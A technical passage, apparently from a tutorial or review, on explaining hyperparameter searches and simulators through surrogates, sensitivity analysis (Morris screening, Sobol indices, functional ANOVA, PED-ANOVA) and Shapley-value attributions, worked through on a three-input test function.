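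The averages include some cases where the explanation got worse. On the "helena" dataset, the bands narrowed by 43% while agreement with the true curves got 20% worse. On "connect-4", they narrowed by 47% while agreement worsened by 4% on average and by 84% for one hyperparameter. A user who saw only the narrower bands would have become more confident in a worse explanation. More splits can also reduce agreement. In one example, it was 5% better after two splits but 28% worse after six.

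The band's weakness is that it comes from the same surrogate whose errors it is supposed to reveal. *ORTHOBO* (2026) points out that if the kernel or another assumption doesn't suit the objective, the predictions and their uncertainty may both be systematically wrong. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes later work that fits short formulas to data from Bayesian optimisation runs. A formula is easier to read than a set of regional plots, but its terms don't show where data are lacking.

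### Spending some trials on the explanation

Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, address the bias during the search. Their method, BOBAX, alternates between trials meant to find a better score and trials meant to make the partial dependence curves more precise. It chooses the second kind by Bayesian algorithm execution, which finds the trials that reveal most about the result of a calculation on an unknown function, in this case the partial dependence curve.

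To score a candidate $x$, the method draws 20 plausible versions of the objective from the Gaussian process and computes the curve for each. Let $e$ be the points and values used in one such calculation. The score is the expected information gain,

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H\big[f(x) \mid \mathcal{D}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[H\big[f(x) \mid \mathcal{D}, e\big]\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the log so far. If knowing the values behind the curve would remove much of the uncertainty about $f(x)$, then measuring $f(x)$ should also reveal much about the curve.

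On five synthetic functions with two to six inputs, the curves from ordinary Bayesian optimisation had 67% more error at the end of the budget than curves from random trials, while those from BOBAX had 3% more. However, the gap between the best score found and the best possible one was about four times as large with BOBAX as with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Moosbauer and colleagues call the two methods comparable. That is fair next to random search, whose gap was about 950 times as large, but the difference might matter to an engineer who needs the last fraction of a per cent.

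An adaptive version stops the explanatory trials once the bands are narrow enough. In neural-network tuning on 15 datasets, it needed about 12 trials to narrow them to ±1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed 23. Its tuned networks were almost as good, with an error rate of 19.9% against 19.4%. By the end of the search, however, its curves were only slightly more accurate than those from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The information gain also takes seconds to minutes to compute for each trial, which is negligible for the four-day trials in the battery work but not for trials that take a second.

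BOBAX doesn't help someone who is given a finished log, but if they can run a few more trials, the same score could help choose them.

### SHAP on a calibration surrogate

In *Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) explain a simulator through a surrogate trained on the optimiser's log. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, such as traders or firms, that follow simple rules. Calibrating it means searching for parameter values that make its output resemble real data, so the objective, called the loss, measures the mismatch between the two. Habtemariam and Lee produced the "real" data with the simulator itself, so the correct parameter values are known.

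Their optimisers improve a whole population of candidates at a time. A surrogate ranks each new batch, and the simulator runs only the half ranked higher. A new candidate therefore enters the log only if the optimiser proposes it and the surrogate ranks it high enough. If the surrogate wrongly ranks a region low, few new trials there will correct the error. Screening can also change where the optimiser searches. In a model of economic growth where the correct starting number of firms was 50, one optimiser's trials started with 48 on average when it worked alone and 68 when a surrogate screened its candidates.

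For each of two simulators, Habtemariam and Lee then applied SHAP to the surrogate from the most accurate run. In the growth model, two of the seven parameters, how much firms learn from experience and how locally knowledge spreads, accounted for 58% of the total influence. They warn that SHAP measures sensitivity over the region the search visited, "not an intrinsic property of the model". The knowledge parameter had a small coefficient, 0.033, but ranked second because the search covered values from 0 to 9.37. For a linear surrogate like this one, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the input's distance from its average, so halving the range would roughly halve the influence.

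The other simulator, a model of an asset market, allows a stricter check. Two of its trading strategies each have a trend coefficient and a bias, with the same permitted ranges, and swapping the strategies leaves the simulated prices unchanged because the equations treat them alike. The two trend coefficients must therefore matter equally over the full range, but SHAP gave them average influences of 35.9 and 18.2. This twofold difference must come from the parameter values the search tried, from errors in the surrogate, or from both.

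The directions of the effects are also doubtful. Habtemariam and Lee call them exact for the growth model because the surrogate is linear, but they are exact only for the surrogate. The surrogate indicates that greater willingness to explore reduces the loss. But the correct value for willingness to explore is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so with the other parameters correct, the loss should increase over most of that scale. The surrogate's direction might still hold on average over the settings the search visited, but the SHAP values can't confirm that.

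A surrogate can guide a search well even if its predictions are too poor to explain the simulator. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. In the asset model, the second-best configuration used a surrogate whose $R^2$ was negative in all 49 iterations. The search still worked because it needed only a rough ranking of candidates. SHAP divides the predicted values themselves among the inputs, so with such a surrogate it would mostly be explaining errors. Habtemariam and Lee discuss $R^2$ curves only for the leading configurations for each simulator, which don't include the two surrogates they explain with SHAP. Their SHAP scores are therefore best treated as hypotheses about the simulators, to be tested with new runs.

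### Checks to run on a log

A plot of each input against the trial number shows when the search settled on a value and whether the input varied at all. If an input didn't vary, the log holds no evidence about its effect. A fault in the optimiser may be the cause, and *HyperSHAP*, discussed later, can help to detect it. Most searches begin with some random trials, as the battery and glycosylation searches did. The optimiser's sampling bias doesn't affect these trials, so they are worth separating from the rest, either to fit a second surrogate or to test the first.

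Cross-validation can understate a surrogate's error when the logged trials are clustered. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026), on combining the abilities of different AI models, cross-validates a surrogate for a tuning problem by leaving out one random point, 20 times for each case. The error was below 10% of the range of scores in most cases and between 10 and 20% in most of the others. Those points formed a regular grid, but in an optimiser's log most of the points left out would have close neighbours near the optimum, which would make the test too easy. Leaving out whole clusters gives a harder and more informative test. The errors and the ratio of squared error to predicted variance should also be reported separately for crowded and sparse regions, because a good average may come almost entirely from the crowded ones.

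Logs from several independent runs are more useful than one long log. In the asset model, five runs of the best configuration ended with parameter errors between 0.09 and 0.50, so they evidently did not all converge to the same solution. If surrogates fitted separately to each run rank the inputs in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the path of one search. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the runs avoided the same region, for example because of a shared screening rule or acquisition function.

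Moosbauer notes that most research on explaining hyperparameters has used small problems with a few numerical inputs, and that many categories or dependent settings are harder to handle. Even on a small problem, the explanation should include the region it applies to. For the test function, $x_2$ and $x_3$ account for similar shares of the variance near $x_1 = \pi/2$, but this doesn't mean that $x_1$ has no effect. If the budget allows even one more trial, it should go in a region that the explanation covers but the existing trials don't. Changing $x_1$ from π/2 to −π/2 at the maximum lowers the score from 17.74 to −3.74, so that one trial is enough to show that $x_1$ matters.

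## Measuring which inputs matter across the whole range

A single trial can show that an input matters, but it can't rank the inputs. Sensitivity analysis can rank them, but which input comes first can depend on which points the analyst compares, what they measure and how many runs they use.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from one point, varies each input across its range while holding the others fixed, and records how much the output varies. From the centre of the test function, (0, 0, 0), the output varies by 2 for $x_1$, 7 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$. From the maximum at (π/2, π/2, π), the figures are 21.48, 7 and 9.74. Each set is correct for its starting point, but neither alone can show that the effect of $x_3$ depends on $x_1$, because the method never changes both inputs at once.

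Changing one input at a time also explores very little of the range. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out that all the method's trials lie inside a sphere that touches the faces of the cube of possible inputs. With three inputs the sphere fills about half the cube, and with ten it fills 0.25%. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used methods that change inputs together. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but fewer than a tenth of the papers had a model that was clearly linear. Modellers do have reasons to use the method, since any change in the output must come from the input they moved, and a model is less likely to crash near a familiar setting.

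### Morris screening

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, kept the single steps but randomised them so they sample many parts of the range. With every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the method works as follows.

1. Choose a grid of levels and a step $\Delta$, and pick a random starting point on the grid.
2. Move one input by $\Delta$, then another from the new point, and so on in random order until all $k$ inputs have moved once. This path takes $k+1$ runs.
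3. For each input, compute its elementary effect,
$$EE_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta},$$
where $x + \Delta e_i$ is the point $x$ with only input $i$ moved.
4. Repeat for $r$ paths, which takes $r(k+1)$ runs in total.
5. For each input, report the mean absolute effect $\mu_i^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum |EE_i|$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the effects.

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. On the test function, with four levels and a step of 2/3, the mean absolute effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ over all possible paths are 7.70, 7.88 and 6.25, so $x_3$ clearly matters. The corresponding spreads are 6.25, 7.88 and 8.84. A large spread means an input's effect varies from place to place, but it doesn't identify the cause, which is the interaction with $x_1$ for $x_3$ and curvature for $x_2$, which has no interactions.

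Ten paths take 40 runs for three inputs and 120 for eleven. Screening can therefore rule out inputs in few runs before an analysis that needs more, but it can miss inputs that matter if the grid levels are badly placed. For example, with three levels at −π, 0 and π, every elementary effect of the test function is zero.

### Dividing up the variance

If the inputs are independent, any function with a finite variance splits into a mean, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on:

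$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The term $f_i$ is the partial dependence curve of $x_i$ minus the mean. The term $f_{ij}$ is whatever the average over the other inputs still contains after one subtracts $f_i$, $f_j$ and $f_0$. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, sets out why this split is useful. Each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance $V$. With $V_u$ as the variance of the term for a group of inputs $u$, each input has two indices:

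$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V} = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{V}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{u \ni i} V_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{V}.$$

Here $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $x_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that $x_i$ accounts for on its own, and the total index $T_i$ adds the share due to its interactions with other inputs. Both are usually called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

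The average of $0.1x_3^4$ is $\pi^4/50$, or 1.948, so the test function splits into

$$f = 3.5 + 2.948\sin x_1 + \big(7\sin^2 x_2 - 3.5\big) + 0.1\Big(x_3^4 - \frac{\pi^4}{5}\Big)\sin x_1 .$$

The variance of the $x_1$ term is $2.948^2/2$, or 4.35, and that of the $x_2$ term is 6.125. There is no term for $x_3$ alone. The last term is the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$. It is a product of two independent factors that each average to zero, so its variance is the product of theirs:

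$$V_{13} = 0.01 \times \Big(\frac{\pi^8}{9} - \frac{\pi^8}{25}\Big) \times \frac{1}{2} = 3.37 .$$

Dividing by the total of 13.84 gives shares of 0.314 for $x_1$ alone, 0.442 for $x_2$ alone and 0.244 for the interaction.

| Index | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.756 |
| Total | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.244 |
| Shapley effect | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | 1 |

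$x_2$ has the largest first-order index, but $x_1$ has the largest total index because its total includes the whole interaction. The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone could fix that input, so it helps in choosing which input to control or measure better. The total index helps in choosing which inputs to ignore, since an input can be fixed at any value without much loss only if its total index is near zero. Someone who dropped $x_3$ because its first-order index is zero would lose a quarter of the variance.

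First-order indices leave interactions out, and total indices count them more than once. Shapley effects apply the Shapley value to variance, and for independent inputs they reduce to an equal split of each interaction among the inputs involved:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|},$$

where $|u|$ is the number of inputs in the group. The effects always add up to 1, which makes them easy to read. The equal split is a convention, though, and here it decides the ranking. If $x_1$ received 53% of the interaction instead of half, it would overtake $x_2$.

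### Estimating the indices

Without a formula, analysts estimate the indices by sampling.

1. Draw two independent random samples, $A$ and $B$, of $N$ points each.
2. For each input $i$, make a copy of $A$ and replace its column $i$ with that of $B$. Call the copy $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on all $k+2$ samples, which takes $N(k+2)$ runs.
4. Estimate the indices from the outputs:

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_v f(B)_v\, f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f_0^2}{V}, \qquad T_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_v \big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{V}.$$

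Row $v$ of $B$ and row $v$ of $A_B^{(i)}$ share only input $i$, so the correlation between their outputs reflects only that input's effect on its own. Row $v$ of $A$ and row $v$ of $A_B^{(i)}$ differ only in input $i$, so the difference between their outputs includes all of that input's interactions. With $k = 11$ inputs and $N = 1{,}000$, the method needs 13,000 runs. Goda's algorithm estimates all the Shapley effects in $N(k+1)$ runs.

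The estimates are noisy. A worked example in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) uses 25,000 runs of the test function and gets first-order indices that sum to 0.768 instead of 0.756. With fewer runs, the choice of formula matters a lot. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tried eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and about 10 to 1,000 runs. The median correlation between estimated and true rankings was about 0.9 for four of them, including the one above, and between 0.2 and 0.35 for the other four. The weaker formulas sometimes produced impossible indices, below 0 or above 1, and even reversed the ranking. The study calculated the "true" indices using the formula above with a larger sample, which may have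 favoured that formula slightly.

Adding a constant to the output should not change any Sobol' index, but it can make estimates of the index much worse. When *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* added about 100 to the test function, a common first-order estimator performed poorly.

The first-order formula above has the same weakness, because it would calculate a difference of about 4 between two numbers near 10,000. The same 2020 paper proposes a new estimator, but subtracting the mean from all the outputs first is a simple precaution.

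These formulas also need their own sampling design, so they can't use an optimiser's log. *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2026 paper on rank statistics, describes estimators that obtain all the first-order indices from one ordinary random sample. For each input, the estimators sort the runs by that input and compare neighbouring outputs, which come from nearly equal values of it. This saves many runs, but it would still give $x_3$ an index of zero on the test function. An optimiser's log also doesn't meet the sampling requirement, because it isn't a random sample.

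### Indices computed from a surrogate

When only a few runs are feasible, analysts usually compute the indices from a surrogate, so the surrogate's errors carry over to the indices. The second-degree polynomial's shares put $x_1$ far ahead of $x_2$. These shares contain no sampling noise, but they are badly wrong for the test function. Reporting the surrogate's accuracy beside the indices would reveal the problem, because this polynomial leaves 78% of the function's variance unexplained.

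*Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) compares indices computed from only the mean prediction of a Gaussian process fitted to the test function with indices computed from the whole process, including its uncertainty. The two methods gave the same values when the surrogate explained more than about 80% of the variance. Below that level, using the whole process gave less erratic values. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes recomputing the indices on many plausible versions of the surrogate and reporting their spread. The spread will be too narrow if every version shares the same wrong assumption.

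*Towards uncertainty quantification of a model for cancer-on-chip experiments* (2026) checks Sobol indices against Morris indices to make its findings more robust. It computes both from the same kind of surrogate, so the comparison can reveal a problem with one of the measures but not an error in the surrogate.

### Ranges and dependent inputs

Changing the range of one input can change the importance of another. If $x_3$ runs only from −π/2 to π/2, the total index of $x_1$ falls from 0.558 to 0.095, even though the range of $x_1$ stays the same. The index of $x_2$ rises to 0.905. *AVaN Pack* (2019) analyses the function with all three inputs between −π/10 and π/10. The interaction practically vanishes over these ranges, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ account for 45% and 55% of the variance.

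The indices also depend on the distribution assumed within each range. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) presents a way to measure how much the indices change with the distribution, and a follow-up from the same year adapts it to independent inputs. For an optimiser, the ranges are often search limits chosen for convenience, so it is worth recomputing the indices with other plausible limits.

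Dependent inputs cause a different problem, because the sampling method builds new points by mixing columns from two samples, and the mixtures may be impossible. For example, mixing the four battery currents would break the ten-minute limit. The easiest remedy there is to analyse only the three free currents. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of investment models, notes that the standard estimators can't process dependent data and lists several workarounds.

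Shapley effects still sum to the output's total variance when inputs are dependent, which is a large part of their appeal. But an input can then be assigned a share through correlation alone. If the output equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, each is assigned half the variance, even though the function doesn't use $x_2$. Dependence also makes the effects harder to estimate, because the analyst must sample some inputs conditionally on others. Goda warns that his algorithm may be much noisier when adapted to dependent inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) uses a Gaussian process surrogate to make larger samples practical, which helps if the surrogate is accurate.

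### Functional ANOVA for tuning data

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) applied the variance decomposition to records of hyperparameter tuning. Its method, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), fits a random forest to the trials. Each tree divides the search space into boxes and predicts one value per box, so the method can average exactly over all hyperparameters but one, weighting each box by its volume. The variance of the resulting curve, divided by the total variance, is the importance of the remaining hyperparameter. The method can score interactions in the same way. In the paper's experiments, a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance, even when there were very many.

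Weighting by volume stops crowded regions of the log from dominating the average, but predictions for sparse regions still rest on few trials. *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets* (2022) therefore adds a step that tests each forest and discards the poor ones before computing importance. High importance also doesn't show how much performance would improve if a setting were tuned. A separate measure, tunability, captures that gain.

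Some hyperparameters exist only when another has a certain value. For example, a model has a number of layers only if the developer chooses a neural network. Analysts commonly drop the trials that lack such a hyperparameter or fill in a default. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* shows that both methods can produce misleading importances. In its test problem, lower scores are better, and a switch $c$ determines whether the score equals $x$, which lies between −5 and −2, or $y$, which lies between 2 and 5. The switch accounts for 94% of the variance. It also determines whether a trial reaches the best half of the scores, and within that half only $x$ matters. But functional ANOVA gave all three inputs equal importance with the incomplete trials dropped, and gave $x$ and $y$ equal importance with defaults filled in.

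The proposed remedy compares values of a setting only among trials where it is active, and gave sensible answers on this problem. The evidence from real tuning data is weaker. On one dataset with six learning algorithms, the importance of each algorithm's top setting correlated at 0.98 with the algorithm's best accuracy. The older version of the method reached 0.92 and 0.93 with the two workarounds. But an algorithm can be accurate without being sensitive to its settings, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the importances are right.

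### Importance near the optimum

An input that explains much of the variance over the whole range may have little effect near the optimum. In the test function, $x_2$ has the largest first-order index, but $x_3$ accounts for nearly all the variance close to the maximum. Variance also weights differences among bad results as heavily as differences among good ones, so a few very bad results can dominate it. In the neural-network data of *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations of settings had very high errors, which made every hyperparameter look unimportant on its own. The suggested remedy is to analyse only the best configurations. Another option is an index that compares the whole distribution of outputs, such as the Cramér–von Mises index, which the rank-based estimators can also compute.

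Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, developed a fast way to measure importance among good results. It takes the best trials, say the top 10%, and a stricter selection, say the top 1%. For each input $i$, let $q_i$ be the density of its values in the larger group and $p_i$ the density in the smaller one. With $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ as the two fractions, the importance is

$$v_i = \Big(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\Big)^2 \int \Big(\frac{p_i(x_i)}{q_i(x_i)} - 1\Big)^2 q_i(x_i)\,dx_i .$$

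If an input's values have the same distribution in both groups, its importance is zero. The method does not account for how much better one good trial is than another, and the version above scores each input separately.

Watanabe and colleagues applied functional ANOVA and PED-ANOVA to predicted accuracies for about 41 million configurations of an image classifier. Over the whole range, functional ANOVA gave 64.73% of the importance to one choice of network operation and 0.00% to TrivialAugment, a switch for automatically altering the training images. PED-ANOVA gave the operation 5.50% and TrivialAugment 28.33% for getting from the top 10% to the top 1%. Part of the difference may come from the samples, because functional ANOVA was so slow that it could use only 10,000 configurations at a time. But the best configurations used all the options for that operation about equally, which supports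 PED-ANOVA's lower figure for it.

Looking only at good results can also reveal an input that first-order indices miss. In the test function, no point with $x_3 = 0$ scores above 8, but about 36% of points with $x_3 = \pm\pi$ do. So $x_3$ strongly affects the chance of a high score, although it has no effect on the average score.

Measures of importance often disagree on real data. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compares functional ANOVA, PED-ANOVA and a third measure based on random forests on seven tasks from the video game Doom, and finds statistical agreement on only two. The measures can disagree without any of them being faulty, because functional ANOVA covers all the trials and PED-ANOVA was set to cover the best tenth. Watanabe and colleagues advise checking that a hyperparameter's importance is low both over the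 whole range and among the best results before dropping it from future searches. In their image classifier, the choice of activation function passed both tests, with importances of 0.01% and 0.40%.

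## Attributing one result to its inputs

Sensitivity indices describe a whole range of settings, but someone who has received a single result, such as a recommended charging protocol, usually wants to know how much each input contributed to it. Resetting one input at a time answers this poorly because it counts interactions more than once, as it did at the test function's maximum. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

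### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which group of employees $S$ comes to work. What employee $i$ adds, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, depends on who is already there. With $k$ employees, the Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders of arrival:

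$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all employees, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ arrives before $i$. With three employees, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other employees, and 1/6 when $S$ contains just one of them.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

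- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games.

Linearity has the weakest intuitive support. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that game theorists have called it mathematically convenient but not innocuous. Without it, one could give every player who contributes anything an equal share and still satisfy the other three axioms.

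Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as players in a cooperative game and its output as the gain. They derived the formula from three properties and argued that these imply symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample using the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with every input equal to 1 and a reference near zero. Changing the inputs from the reference to 1 in a fixed order gives the last input practically all the credit. This method has all three properties but isn't symmetric, so symmetry is a separate assumption.

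### What it means to remove an input

The formula needs a value for every group of inputs, but most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. The analyst has to decide what replaces them, and this decision, the removal rule, is what makes the Shapley value a method for explaining models. Let $x$ be the point to explain, $x_S$ the inputs that stay and $\bar S$ the inputs removed. Three rules are common:

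$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

With a fixed reference, the removed inputs take their values from one chosen point $r$, such as a default setting. Independent replacement draws their values from a set of background points, regardless of the values of the inputs that stay, and averages the outputs. Much of the literature calls this marginal or interventional. Conditional replacement also averages the outputs, but only over values that occur together with those of the inputs that stay.

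The rules give different attributions for the earlier example, where $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Suppose both inputs have mean 0 and equal 1 at the point to explain.

| Inputs kept | Fixed reference (0, 0) | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

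Only the third row differs. Under conditional replacement, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1 too, so $x_2$ gets half the credit. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axioms apply to the game $v$, and $x_2$ does add something in the conditional game. The axioms don't guarantee the corresponding property for the function $f$.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue for independent replacement. A program's inputs cause its output, however the quantities they represent are related in the world. To find an input's effect, one sets its value by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would, and independent replacement calculates the result. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then assumed independence to make it computable. Janzing and colleagues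 reject that definition and consider the approximation the correct measure.

Replacing inputs independently causes a problem when they depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with an input $x_3$ that always equals $x_1x_2$. Replacing $x_3$ alone produces points that break this equation. The model has learned nothing about these points, but its outputs there still affect the scores. The sampling method can also change the total to be divided among the inputs. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, and the inputs are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the mean output is 0.5 if one takes both inputs from the same background point, but 0.25 if one draws each separately.

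Conditional replacement avoids impossible points. It can also reveal that a model relies indirectly on something, such as a protected characteristic, through a correlated input. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that conditional replacement is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But the scores depend on which inputs the analyst lists. With a third copy of $x_1$ in the example, each input would get 1/3. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one input can also change the scores of unrelated inputs.

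The conditional averages are also hard to estimate, because each subset of inputs has its own distribution and these distributions are rarely known. With continuous inputs, usually no other row in the data shares any of the point's values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input then gets the same score, whatever the function. Analysts therefore model the distributions, for instance as Gaussian. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables. Chen and colleagues warn that the quality of such approximations is hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are known only in very simple cases.

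Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed reference. It requires no input distribution, gives a score of zero to any input that doesn't affect the function's output, and lets the user choose a relevant comparison. For a rejected loan applicant, the reference could use the applicant's own age, so that the scores cover only things the applicant can change. But the choice of reference can be arbitrary. In a linear model described by Chen and colleagues, with a reference of all zeros, the score for a person's sex was 0 or −10 depending on which sex was coded as 0. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer to average over many references.

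In optimisation, the setting in use before the search is often a natural reference. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains a tuned model by starting from the default hyperparameters, switching each subset to its tuned values and recording the performance. Each subset's value therefore comes from a single trial, and the $2^k$ trials form a two-level factorial design with the reference at one corner and the result at the opposite one. Three inputs require only six trials besides those two corners, so an engineer could sometimes run them on the real system instead of using a surrogate.

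For an objective function, a fixed reference or independent replacement is usually the better choice, because the inputs are settings and the aim is to learn what changing them would do. Conditional replacement based on an optimiser's log would pick up correlations that the search created. If the optimiser always raised two settings together and only one affected the result, the other would still receive part of the attribution. Where real constraints link the inputs, as with the battery currents, attributing the result to the free inputs alone is often simpler. When the inputs are independent, independent and conditional replacement give the same scores.

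### The test function at its maximum

The test function has three inputs, so there are eight subsets. At (π/2, π/2, π), their values under independent replacement from the uniform distribution, and against the fixed reference (0, 0, 0), are:

| Inputs kept | Uniform distribution | Reference (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.50 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 6.45 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 7.00 | 7 |
| $x_3$ | 3.50 | 0 |
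| $x_1, x_2$ | 9.95 | 8 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 14.24 | 10.74 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 7.00 | 7 |
| all | 17.74 | 17.74 |

For $x_1$ against the uniform distribution, the formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(6.45-3.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(9.95-7.00) + \tfrac{1}{6}(14.24-3.50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(17.74-7.00) = 6.84.$$

The scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 3.50 and 3.90. The three scores add up to 14.24, the difference between the maximum and the mean of 3.5.

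These numbers come from the variance decomposition in the previous section. At this point the term for $x_1$ alone is 2.95, the term for $x_2$ alone is 3.50, and the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 7.79. As with Shapley effects, $x_1$ and $x_3$ each get half of the interaction, and that half accounts for all of $x_3$'s 3.90. If $x_3$ got less than 45% of the interaction, it would rank last. Kumar and colleagues give an extreme case of the same rule, in which independent inputs with mean zero are multiplied together and each gets an equal share of the product, even if one is far larger than the rest.

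With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the scores are 5.87, 7.00 and 4.87, so $x_2$ moves from last place to first. Both sets of scores are correct. Setting $x_2 = \pi/2$ instead of 0 adds 7 to the output, but a random value of $x_2$ already adds half of that on average.

An optimiser's log can be a misleading source of background points. The last row of this table uses the earlier log, in which only $x_1$ had settled:

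| Reference | Output to start from | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the range | 3.50 | 6.84 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| The point (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5.87 | 7.00 | 4.87 |
| Trials settled at $x_1 = \pi/2$ | 6.45 | 0 | 3.50 | 7.79 |

With the log as the reference, $x_1$ gets a score of zero because every background point already has the best value of $x_1$. This score doesn't mean that $x_1$ is safe to change.

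Checking the efficiency axiom can't reveal a bad surrogate. The second-degree polynomial fitted earlier predicts 5.07 at this point, and its scores against the uniform distribution are 1.41, 0.17 and 0. These add up exactly to the difference between that prediction and the polynomial's mean, but that difference is only 1.57, while the true difference is 14.24.

The path from the reference to the result matters too. Integrated gradients, a method for functions with known slopes, moves all the inputs from the reference to the result together along a straight line, and credits each input with the change it causes on the way:

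$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Starting from (0, 0, 0), this gives scores of 1.77 for $x_1$, 7.00 for $x_2$ and 8.97 for $x_3$. They add up to 17.74, as the Shapley values do, but $x_3$ now ranks first. Most of the growth in $x_3^4$ comes late on the path, when $\sin x_1$ is already large, so $x_3$ gets most of the credit for the interaction. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel has known slopes, so the method would work on many surrogates.

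### Exact enumeration and sampling

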